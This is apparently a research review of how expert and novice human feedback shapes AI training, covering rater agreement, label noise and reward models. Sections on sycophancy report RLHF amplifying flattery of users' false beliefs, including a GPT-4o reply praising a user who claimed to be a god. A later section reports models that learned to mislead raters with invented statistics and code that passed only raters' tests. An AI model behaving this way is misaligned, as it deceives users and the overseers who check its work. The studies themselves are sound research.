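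Information about the agent can also distract its trainer. Li, Hung and colleagues (2013), in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, had 51 people train agents to play Tetris by praise and criticism. Some saw a chart of the lines their agent had cleared in each game, while others saw a chart of how uncertain it was about its moves. Both charts led people to give more feedback than the control group:

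| Chart | People | Extra feedback | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | 926.5 |
| Performance | 16 | 165% | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 390% | 645.1 |

The trainers who saw a chart of the agent's uncertainty gave the most feedback but trained the worst agents. This is likely because the software calculated uncertainty from how closely the current situation resembled others that had already received feedback. Any button press could therefore lower the bar on the chart, whether or not the trainer's judgment was right. Li and colleagues quote the management saying "you get what you measure". But neither group's agents differed significantly from the control group's (p = 0.27 for the performance chart and 0.24 for the uncertainty chart), so the experiment does not establish that either chart affected how well the agents learned.

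A later report on the experiment, *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* by Li, Whiteson and colleagues, found that among people who saw the uncertainty chart, those who scored higher on empathy trained worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). Perhaps they were the most eager to reduce the uncertainty shown on the chart. The researchers tested 24 such correlations, though, so this one could be a coincidence.

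Specific advice may be more useful than a chart. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, May 2026) describes software that reviews each demonstration and suggests changes. For example, it might advise an operator to grip an object by its edge so that the robot's other hand has room to take it. Three novices controlled a humanoid robot that had to pass an object from one hand to the other and drop it in a bin. The operator who received advice succeeded in 87% of 30 attempts, compared with 67% and 53% for the two who received none.

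With so few operators, the difference may just reflect who was better at the task. The measure of success also favours the advice, because an attempt passed if it had no more than three errors, and the same software identified the errors and gave the advice. Narayanan and colleagues did not train a robot on the demonstrations. An experienced colleague might do the same job faster than the software. Human experts took an average of 15 seconds to review an attempt, while the software took 43 seconds, or 20 if it started during the attempt.

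Another option is to ask novices for a different kind of feedback. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) asked ten people to rate an agent's actions and ten others to suggest actions. None of the twenty knew anything about machine learning. The suggestions were more accurate than the ratings, and people were willing to give them for longer.

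### Lessons in how to teach

A chart or an automatic reviewer helps while it is switched on, but instruction could give people a skill they keep. Sena and Howard cite Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) as evidence that guidance can change people's teaching strategies and improve the results.

Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, taught novices to score the movements of a robot arm that was learning to reach a target. With distances in millimetres, the ideal score was

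reward = −0.01 · (distance from target² + size of movement²)

This formula does not include the direction of the movement. If the arm is 40 millimetres from the target and jumps straight to it, the score is −0.01 · (1,600 + 1,600) = −32. If it moves 10 millimetres the wrong way, the score is −0.01 · (1,600 + 100) = −17. Most people would surely give the jump the higher score. But the robot adds up the rewards it expects in future, so it can learn that getting closer will reduce later penalties. The penalty for large movements encourages smooth motion and protects the robot from damage. Even someone who can steer the arm perfectly would need to know all this to score it well.

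Ten novices practised with the ideal score displayed beside their own, while another ten practised without it. Sun and colleagues report that the guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on the skill people had practised and by 70% on a new one. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (2024) reports similar gains of 79% and 64% for demonstrations, after novices saw recommended actions beside their own. These are relative improvements, so they don't show how close people came to ideal teaching.

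In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) provide the strongest evidence that teaching is a separate skill from performing. They began with scripted demonstrations in a simulator, all of which completed the task. Policies trained on consistent demonstrations grasped an object in 87.5% of attempts. Success fell to 10% when only the path varied, and to 2.5% when only the gripper angle or only the timing varied. Each policy learned from 30 demonstrations, which may be too few to learn several ways of doing the same thing.

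The researchers then gave ten novices augmented-reality headsets that displayed a corridor for the hand to follow, the correct angle for the gripper and a speed limit. Another ten novices practised the same number of times without these cues. After 90 practice demonstrations, everyone recorded new ones without any cues, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each person's recordings. Two months later, the same people returned and taught new tasks without a refresher. The table shows how often the policies succeeded on a real robot:

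| Task | Trained with cues | Practised without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Lift a prism, before practice | 14% | 17% |
| Lift a prism, after practice | 75% | 15% |
| Lift a cube, before practice | 22% | 22% |
| Lift a cube, after practice | 91% | 25% |
| Put two objects in a bowl in order | 55% | 0% |
| Reach round an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Pick up fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

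Before training the policies, the researchers replayed the demonstrations on the robot and confirmed that every one completed the task, so the untrained novices could do the task without being able to teach it. Practice alone did not help them, whereas in Sakr and colleagues' button task, robots learned much better from people's later demonstrations. A third group of novices received live warnings about problems such as speed and collisions while recording. Their robots did little better than those taught by people without warnings, scoring 20% on the prism and 27% on the cube.

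The cues mainly taught people to be consistent. This is compatible with the finding that the best adviser has broad experience, because a teacher can cover many situations and still handle each one the same way every time. In the obstacle task, everyone demonstrated routes on both sides of the obstacle. The trained group's policies still used both routes, and they succeeded more often on each.

These results come from one robot, one learning algorithm and ten people per group. Experts designed the cues, so the approach still depends on someone who knows what the learner needs. A policy with more data might tolerate more variation and benefit less from training its teachers. No experts taught the robot, so we don't know whether an experienced operator would have done better than the trained novices.

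## When do experts and lay raters prefer different answers?

Someone who gives preference labels to a chatbot only has to recognise the better of two answers, not write one. Developers can hire specialists for this or recruit crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online and usually have no training in the subject. Several recent studies had both groups judge the same texts. In some, the lay raters' errors were mostly random, while in others the lay raters tended to share preferences that differed from the experts'.

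### How researchers measure agreement

A raw percentage can make raters look more consistent than they are. Suppose two people each call 80% of answers "good" without reading them. Both will say "good" 64% of the time and "bad" 4% of the time, so they will agree on 68% of answers by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people actually agree on 84% of answers, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For scores on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size.

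Weighted kappa also falls when one rater is more generous than the other. If one person scores three answers 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, their weighted kappa is only 0.25, even though they rank the answers in the same order. Their preference labels would match, because a label records only which answer is better. A low kappa therefore doesn't always mean that two groups would train a reward model differently.

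### Crowdworkers see more empathy than experts do

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared crowdworkers with three experts on 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The experts were two senior communications professors and a junior scholar, all co-authors of the paper. Both groups answered the same 21 questions, drawn from four rating schemes that each covered 50 conversations.

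Experts agreed with each other (median pairwise weighted kappa of 0.58) more than they agreed with the crowd (0.33). The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, which is a systematic bias. Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay raters give writers credit for meaning well, while experts look at the text itself.

The crowdworkers' errors included noise as well as a shared tendency to rate too high. In 48% of the conversations where the experts found the supporter dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the other person's feelings or shown understanding. No two experts ever split in this way. In one conversation, the supporter replied that everyone wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something everybody has. Of four crowdworkers, one read the reply as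 validating, one as encouraging the person to say more, one as showing understanding and one as dismissive.

Crowdworkers for one rating scheme received up to an hour of training, but they still agreed with experts less than experts agreed with each other on whether a response explored the person's feelings (a kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.74 to 0.84). Only one crowdworker rated each of these conversations, so noise may explain part of the difference. On whether a response expressed warmth or concern, the same crowdworkers had a kappa of 0.70 with the experts' median score, while pairs of experts reached only 0.35 to 0.56. This comparison favours the crowdworkers because a median of three scores is steadier than one person's score, but lay raters still seem to recognise warmth quite well.

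The experts may not have been right where the groups differed. For nine of the questions, the people who had asked for support also rated the responses. On six of these, the crowd agreed with them more than the experts did (median kappa 0.33 against 0.11). If the aim is to make a distressed person feel understood, that person's report is important evidence. However, Kumar and colleagues warn that support-seekers and crowdworkers may both have inflated their scores to be polite. This would raise weighted kappa even if the two groups disagreed about which responses were best.

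### What counts as good prose?

Expert and lay preferences differ more in literary writing, where there is less likely to be a correct answer. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 expert writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers and three language models received the same instructions to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The researchers also fine-tuned one model, GPT-4o, on the complete works of 30 of those authors.

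The writers then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They never judged their own work. So did 131 college-educated lay judges from the United States and Britain. A majority of three experts or five lay judges decided each pair:

| Question | AI text | Pairs | Experts preferred the human text | Lay judges preferred the human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
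| Better writing | Prompted | 150 | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Better writing | Fine-tuned | 90 | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Closer to the author's style | Prompted | 150 | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Closer to the author's style | Fine-tuned | 90 | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Experts strongly preferred human writing to prompted AI writing, but both experts and lay raters preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing. The models dated from 2024, so experts might judge prompted writing from current models differently.

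Experts and lay judges gave different reasons for their choices. Lay judges often chose a passage because it flowed well, was better organised or was easier to follow. When they mentioned emotion, they tended to call a passage "moving" or "powerful" without explaining why. Experts wrote longer explanations (126 words on average against 79) and more often quoted particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives, imagery and rhythm, and they criticised repetition and overwriting. One lay judge complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long. This is a reasonable comment on readability, but Wallace is famous for long sentences, so they may have made the passage a better imitation.

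The companion paper *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) analysed individual choices by the 28 writers and a larger group of 516 general readers. On the quality of prompted writing, agreement (kappa) was 0.41 among the experts and only 0.08 among the general readers. Random choices would also produce a kappa near zero, but they would split about evenly, and the general readers favoured the AI text. The published odds ratio of 1.82 works out at about 57% of their choices, compared with about 27% of the experts'. The general readers therefore shared a weak preference but differed widely as individuals, and recruiting more of them would not have led to the experts' verdict.

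Fine-tuning reduced the difference between experts and general readers but did not remove it. When judging writing quality, experts had an estimated 58% chance of choosing the fine-tuned AI text, compared with 70% for general readers, according to the paper's statistical model (p < 0.001). Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference after fine-tuning, but they compared majority verdicts on only 90 pairs.

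Experts seem to have been reacting to specific flaws in the AI's writing. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts liked a prompted passage less the more confidently the software flagged it, and this pattern was much weaker among general readers. Measurable features of style, particularly the density of clichés, accounted for 16.4% of the effect among experts, so most of it remains unexplained.

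The experts may have agreed partly because most had trained in similar programmes. The same group had also written the human texts and judged them. They could have recognised good writing, the kind of writing their teachers praised, or both.

### Raters can agree and still be wrong

Agreement among raters is a common test of their quality. SummEval, a collection of summaries published in 2021, shows why this test can fail. It contains 1,600 summaries, made by 16 computer systems from 100 news articles. Three experts with a background in summarisation research and five crowdworkers scored each one from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, reanalysed the scores and found these correlations:

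| Criterion | One expert and the other experts | One crowdworker and the other crowdworkers | Expert average and crowd average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Fluency | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Relevance | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

Crowdworkers agreed fairly well with one another but hardly at all with experts. Noise cannot explain this. If both groups were measuring the same quality with random errors, the correlation between their averages would be about

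√(reliability of the expert average × reliability of the crowd average)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a group's average scores that would reappear if similar raters repeated the work. For coherence, it was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd. If both groups had been judging the same thing, their average scores should have had a correlation of about 0.81, but the correlation was 0.04.

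A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose differences between scores come from the real quality of the summaries (with variance Q), a lean that the whole group shares (L) and individual slips (S). The correlation between two raters from the same group is then

(Q + L) / (Q + L + S)

The shared lean raises agreement just as much as real quality does. If Q is 0 and L and S are both 1, two raters' scores have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging five raters' scores cuts the variance from slips to a fifth, which raises the reliability to 1 / 1.2 = 0.83. These values are close to the crowd's actual ones, even though the scores in this example contain no information about quality. Adding more raters would raise the reliability further without changing that.

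In Narayanan's reanalysis, the news article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, and the system that wrote the summary accounted for essentially none. For experts, the system accounted for 18% to 34%. A developer choosing between summarisation systems could therefore learn almost nothing from the crowd's scores. The reanalysis doesn't show which features of the articles affected those scores.

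*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares crowd and expert ratings using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. On fluency, alpha was −0.39, which means that the two groups disagreed more than they would by chance. This fits Narayanan's correlation of 0.05 if one group consistently gave higher scores, because such a difference lowers alpha but doesn't affect correlation. Haldar and colleagues suggest that their AI judges may have marked down fluency because every summary is in lower case. Crowdworkers might have done the same.

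Haldar and colleagues also describe the crowd as rating the four criteria almost interchangeably, which may be too strong. In Narayanan's analysis, the average correlation between criteria was 0.54 for the crowd and 0.44 for the experts, and the crowd's scores did not match the experts' overall impression.

The experts' agreement should be discounted somewhat because they rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores in the second. Their alpha was 0.41 in the first round and 0.71 in the second, while the crowdworkers reached 0.49 in a single anonymous round. A developer who chose raters by their independent agreement would have picked the crowd. Narayanan concludes only that the two groups are not interchangeable. Finding out which is right would require evidence from outside both groups, such as a check of each statement in a summary against the article.

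### When the crowd is only noisy

In other tasks, lay raters' errors do scatter around the expert's answer. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) examined hate speech labels for German-language material from TikTok. One expert labelled 120 items without seeing the crowd's labels and matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them (κ = 0.73). Where the crowdworkers had been unanimous, the expert agreed with them on 96.3% of items.

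The expert also agreed with individual crowdworkers (average κ = 0.65) more than the crowdworkers agreed with one another (0.47). Random errors would produce this pattern, because two crowdworkers can both make mistakes, while in a comparison with an accurate expert only the crowdworker is likely to. If the expert were always right and the crowdworkers' errors were purely random, the expected agreement between the expert and a crowdworker would be roughly the square root of 0.47, or 0.69. The observed 0.65 is close to that, although the study had only one expert.

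In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), experts labeling online comments that target people inappropriately agreed with one another more than crowdworkers did (κ = 0.58 against 0.36). But the crowd's majority vote came closer to the experts' labels than individual crowdworkers' labels did.

In these tasks, raters apply a category that most adults already know. But the SummEval criteria sound just as familiar, so a developer can't tell from the wording of a question whether a crowd's ratings will be noisy or biased. Having an expert label a small sample is a cheap way to check.

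### MultiPref and disagreement among experts

MultiPref is closer to the data that developers use to train chatbots. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a set of 10,461 pairs of answers, each judged four times, with 227 annotators in all. For each pair, two judgments came from people with a relevant graduate degree and two from ordinary crowdworkers. The annotators said which answer was better and whether the difference was slight or clear.

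*Diverging Preferences* (2024), an early analysis, found low agreement, with conflicting preferences in about 39% of the pairs and a weighted kappa of 0.27. It attributed most of the conflict to causes other than simple noise.

In *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), the measured gap between experts and the crowd depends heavily on how the researcher handles disagreements between the two experts. They disagreed on 50.1% of pairs, counting cases in which one chose a winner and the other called a tie, so it is hard to say what "the expert answer" is. If the researcher counts every split as a tie, experts and crowd name opposite winners on only 2.5% of pairs. If the researcher instead settles splits in favour of the answer labelled A, the figure is 29.8%.

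To avoid this problem, Jha looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Since unanimous pairs are probably easier than average, the groups may differ more on the rest.

Two groups of knowledgeable people can also disagree with each other. In MT-Bench, another collection of chatbot answers, there were 246 items on which the benchmark's authors were unanimous and a group of recruited experts was too. The two groups gave different labels on 30.5% of these items and named opposite winners on 8.5%. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that hiring different experts can change about as many labels as replacing experts with crowdworkers.

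Much of the disagreement in MultiPref did not favour any particular chatbot. The experts' labels and the crowd's labels put the six chatbots in the same order, and switching groups changed each chatbot's win rate by less than 3 percentage points. Shifts of that size can change the order when more chatbots are closely matched. Jha estimates that switching groups would change the order of a ten-model ranking 86% of the time. Even when the two groups produce the same ranking, they can disagree on many individual labels, which are what a reward model learns from.

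The disagreement doesn't fit the Boltzmann model of the fallible trainer very well. In that model, people disagree less when one option is much better. Jha found that the groups disagreed about as much when the two chatbots were far apart in overall quality (51%) as when they were closely matched (48%). This is weak evidence against the model, because the better chatbot doesn't always give the better answer.

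Developers often use language models as raters and check them against people, but these models do not settle whether experts or lay raters are right. Three models that Jha tested agreed with the crowd more than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. On SummEval, the largest model that Narayanan tested had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd. In the empathy study, a model shown three expert-scored examples reached a median kappa of 0.60 with the experts. A claim that an AI rater agrees with humans therefore means little unless it specifies whether those humans were experts or lay raters.

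### Doctors, therapists and patients

In medicine, experts and lay people often judge different qualities. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) reports ratings of physicians' answers to medical questions. Experts gave the answers an average of 5.0 for accuracy, style and precision. Patients gave them 2.5 for trust, 2.1 for how easy they were to understand and 2.3 for emotional tone. These scores do not contradict each other, because an accurate answer can still confuse a patient. The experts' scores had a standard deviation of zero, which may mean that the experts used the physicians' answers as the standard for judging other answers.

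*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate chatbots' answers to questions patients might ask. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. With Gemini, lay people tended to put more trust in the answers that physicians rated more accurate. With so few raters, either pattern could be specific to the people who took part.

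Experts and lay people can also agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and general users rated language models' answers more highly than answers written by therapists. Their training did not lead the therapists to prefer their own profession's writing, though it may have done so for the novelists and poets.

### Whose judgment should count?

If experts and lay raters prefer different answers, a developer has to decide whom to follow. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the choice depends on why the developer is consulting annotators, and distinguishes three roles they could play.

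In the first role, extension, annotators apply the developer's existing view of how the chatbot should behave to cases the developer has no time to consider. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. The relevant expertise is knowing what the developer wants, so even a skilled physician would be a poor choice if they rejected the company's policy on medical advice.

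In the second role, annotators supply evidence about something the developer doesn't know. A pharmacist's answer about whether a dose is safe deserves more weight because it is more likely to be true, but the best evidence about whether the public would find a joke offensive may come from a representative sample of the public. Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless chatbots in this category because the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

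The third role is authority, where annotators' decisions count because of who the annotators are, much as a vote counts whether or not the voter is well informed. A single crowdworker lacks this authority, but Coyne argues that a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their decisions. Choosing only experts would undermine the group's claim to represent everyone. One objection is that annotators cannot have authority over the developer because they work for it. Coyne replies that organisations can create independent bodies, as governments do with some agencies.

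The roles call for different ways of hiring people and handling disagreement:

| Role | Whom to choose | Is agreement a sign of quality? | What to do with a split vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Yes | Usually settle on one answer |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Yes | Usually settle on one answer |
| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know public opinion well | No | Keep the percentages |
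| Authority | A random, representative sample | No | Use a fair procedure, such as majority rule |

SummEval shows a weakness in the second row, because its crowdworkers would have passed a test of agreement. A developer who wants facts also needs some questions with known answers. The last two rows change how to interpret the literary study. If a company wants to know what most people enjoy reading, the general readers' kappa of 0.08 reflects the variety of public taste and is no reason to replace them with experts. But crowdworkers don't necessarily represent the public, and the readers in that study had all been to college.

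Annotators cannot coherently fill some roles at the same time. A developer cannot claim that annotators represent the public while removing those who disagree with the company. Coyne warns that such a claim could also let a company appear to share responsibility for a chatbot's behaviour while keeping control of it. Annotators can more coherently provide evidence and hold authority at the same time. People accept a jury's verdict, for example, partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because jurors are chosen at random.

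Annotators given vague instructions, such as to check that answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless", may apply company policy, their own beliefs or what they think the public believes. Coyne suggests that this may explain some of the low agreement between annotators. If so, some of the apparent effect of expertise could come from differences in how people understood the task.

Coyne mainly recommends splitting the judgment into parts and choosing suitable people for each. Physicians could judge whether a medical answer is correct, and patients whether they understand it. MultiPref's format would allow something like this, since its annotators gave separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. But a policy trains on a single reward, so someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for clarity when an answer can't have both, and medical knowledge doesn't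 settle that. Coyne suggests that a developer might ask annotators to decide some questions as representatives of their community, such as how to weigh helpfulness against harmfulness.

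## Does a language model trained by experts turn out better?

Experts and lay raters often prefer different answers, but training on their labels wouldn't necessarily produce different chatbots. Labels affect a chatbot only through the reward model used to train it, and this process reduces the effect of some labeling errors and amplifies that of others.

A direct test would train two otherwise identical language models, one on experts' preference labels and one on lay people's. No published study seems to have done this, although the MultiPref dataset contains both kinds of label for the same answers. The closest experiments vary something else, such as how many labels are wrong or whether a physician or a machine wrote the scoring guide.

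### Careless labels shrink the reward

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use a simple model of careless raters. If a share p of careful people would choose answer A over answer B, a rater with attentiveness η chooses A with probability

½ + η · (p − ½)

A careful rater has η = 1, and someone who tosses a coin has η = 0. Suppose 60% of careful raters prefer A. Raters with η = 0.5 then choose A 55% of the time. If the reward model uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, it learns a reward gap of 0.20 from them, instead of the 0.41 it would learn from careful raters. A still has the higher reward, as it does for any η above zero, but the developer needs more labels to be equally sure of that, about four times as many at η = 0.5.

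*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench, where they have to pick the better of two answers. The models scored 80.4% when a quarter of their training labels were random, 75.7% when half were and 53.2% when all were.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly reversed labels in a public set of chatbot preferences. Reversing 10% of them lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But accuracy doesn't reflect some of the damage, because it measures only which answer scores higher, not by how much. The average score gap between good and bad answers halved with 16% wrong labels in a small model and 33% in a larger one.

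Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers. The more labels were wrong, the less this selection helped, and with half of them reversed it was no better than choosing at random. Even then, the reward model's scores for the chosen answers rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were improving.

Mistakes on close calls did the most harm. Reversing the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% where they were furthest apart left it largely intact. This matters for novices, who probably make their mistakes mainly on close calls. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) also describes disagreement as highest on complex or ambiguous prompts. However, Wu reversed every label in the targeted group,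 while a novice who guessed would get about half right.

### A small lean can take over the policy

Bias is more dangerous. If 62% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief to one that corrects it, the reward model learns to score the agreeing answer 0.49 higher.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what happens next. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. RLHF usually rewards a policy for high scores and penalises it for moving away from the original model. The best compromise multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(c · reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The constant c sets how hard training pushes towards reward. If all agreeing answers have one reward and all correcting answers have another, then

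odds of agreeing after training = odds before · exp(c · gap)

Suppose the original model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. The table shows how often it agrees after training:

| Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | c = 1 | c = 4 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 29% | 64% | 97% |
| 55% | 23% | 36% | 65% |
| 45% | 17% | 10% | 3% |

Under strong optimisation, a model almost always gives the answer that most raters prefer, even if the majority is only 62%. It almost never gives an answer that only 45% prefer, so it can end up more truthful than its typical rater. Hiring better raters therefore helps most when it changes which answer the majority prefers. Carelessness alone cannot change the majority's preference, because it moves the raters towards an even split but not past it.

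Because real answers vary in quality, the reward depends on the average log-odds of raters' choices, not on how many comparisons each kind of answer wins. Nine pairs in which 60% of raters prefer agreement together count for less than one pair in which 98% prefer the correction. An error that nearly everyone notices can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for flattery.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best reply from a set, larger sets made the selected reply more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the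 others, as the theory predicts.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour answers that agree with the user because those answers seem kinder or because the raters share the user's mistake. Subject experts should be less likely to share the mistake, but they can like a reassuring tone as much as other raters do.

In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it extremely sycophantic. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), when a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

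Developers can also correct a known bias without replacing their raters. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes adding training pairs that label the answer with the superficially attractive feature as worse. Both remedies work only if someone has noticed the bias, and the first also needs a way to recognise false beliefs.

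### Models that learned to mislead their raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how training on human feedback can affect the people who check a model's work. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

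For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their raters, who typically tried two or three simple tests of their own.

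The raters had relevant experience. For the questions, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers who had done such tasks before, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programs, they hired ten students of computer science or electronic engineering who knew Python. Raters had three minutes for each question or ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. These limits applied only when raters were testing the models, and the people whose judgments trained the first reward model had no time limit.

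| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

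Approval rose in all three cases, but the models became barely more accurate. In the first case, raters choosing between two answers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The trained models invented statistics, quoted selectively and made wrong arguments more coherent. Their programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on tests. In one case, the trained model's faulty program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed a rater's first test.

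Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers, the study's closest equivalent to perfect expert labels. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the raters' skill, which they name as a limitation. Real experts' labels would fall somewhere between the two rewards, and the experiment can't show where.

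Later work has mostly explained the result rather than replicating it. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper, treats it as an example of how a slightly wrong reward can suddenly change a policy's behaviour, but it includes no new raters. Shapira and colleagues describe a mechanism that produces one kind of misleading answer. No follow-up from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared novice and expert raters in the same experiment.

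### Removing unreliable raters

If bad labels do lasting damage, a developer could try to identify the raters who give them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for raters who contradicted themselves (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). One rater saw the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

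Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistent raters' errors did not cancel out.

It is less clear that the new verdicts were better. A person who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, and this alone could make consistent raters look stricter. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered data, and call the effect on reward models an open question. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so a developer would have to check people's labels rather than screen applicants by background.

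Asking raters to explain their choices is a weaker check than it seems. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and justify each choice. In 200 cases, the page asking for a justification presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. They didn't notice the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer.

Cai and Li look for careless raters among a chatbot's own users, who know what they wanted from their question but have no reason to label carefully. The chatbot shows each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If careful users prefer the stronger model 70% of the time and a particular user chooses it 60% of the time, the formula above gives

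η = (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.5

The developer can then train only on labels from users with a high η. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the trained model. But the method measures agreement with the majority. A specialist who often notices mistakes in the stronger model's fluent answers that most users miss would get a low η, and the filter would remove the most valuable labels.

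### Spreading a few careful labels

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) have people carefully label a small set of examples and language models label the rest. The human annotators follow a strict protocol that requires them to check facts with a search engine and run code with a language model, but they make the final decision themselves.

A reward model trained on machine labels then predicts the human labels. For each pair it gets wrong, the software finds up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. When the model is right, the software finds four pairs if the model is 60% confident and one if it is 90% confident. Language models label these new pairs after seeing similar examples labelled by people. After eight rounds, the software processes tens of millions more pairs without human help.

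Liu and colleagues trained their final reward models on 26 million pairs. One of these models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 across seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. They report that removing parts of the process, including the human labels, made the results worse.

One careful label can influence many others, which makes expert labour more affordable but also makes any bias shared by the few people who provide those labels more harmful. Liu and colleagues did not compare experts with lay annotators. Their annotators had search engines and AI tools, which may have supplied some of an expert's knowledge.

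### Do specialists' labels make better reward models?

For the public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the language for non-English tasks. General questions had no such requirement.

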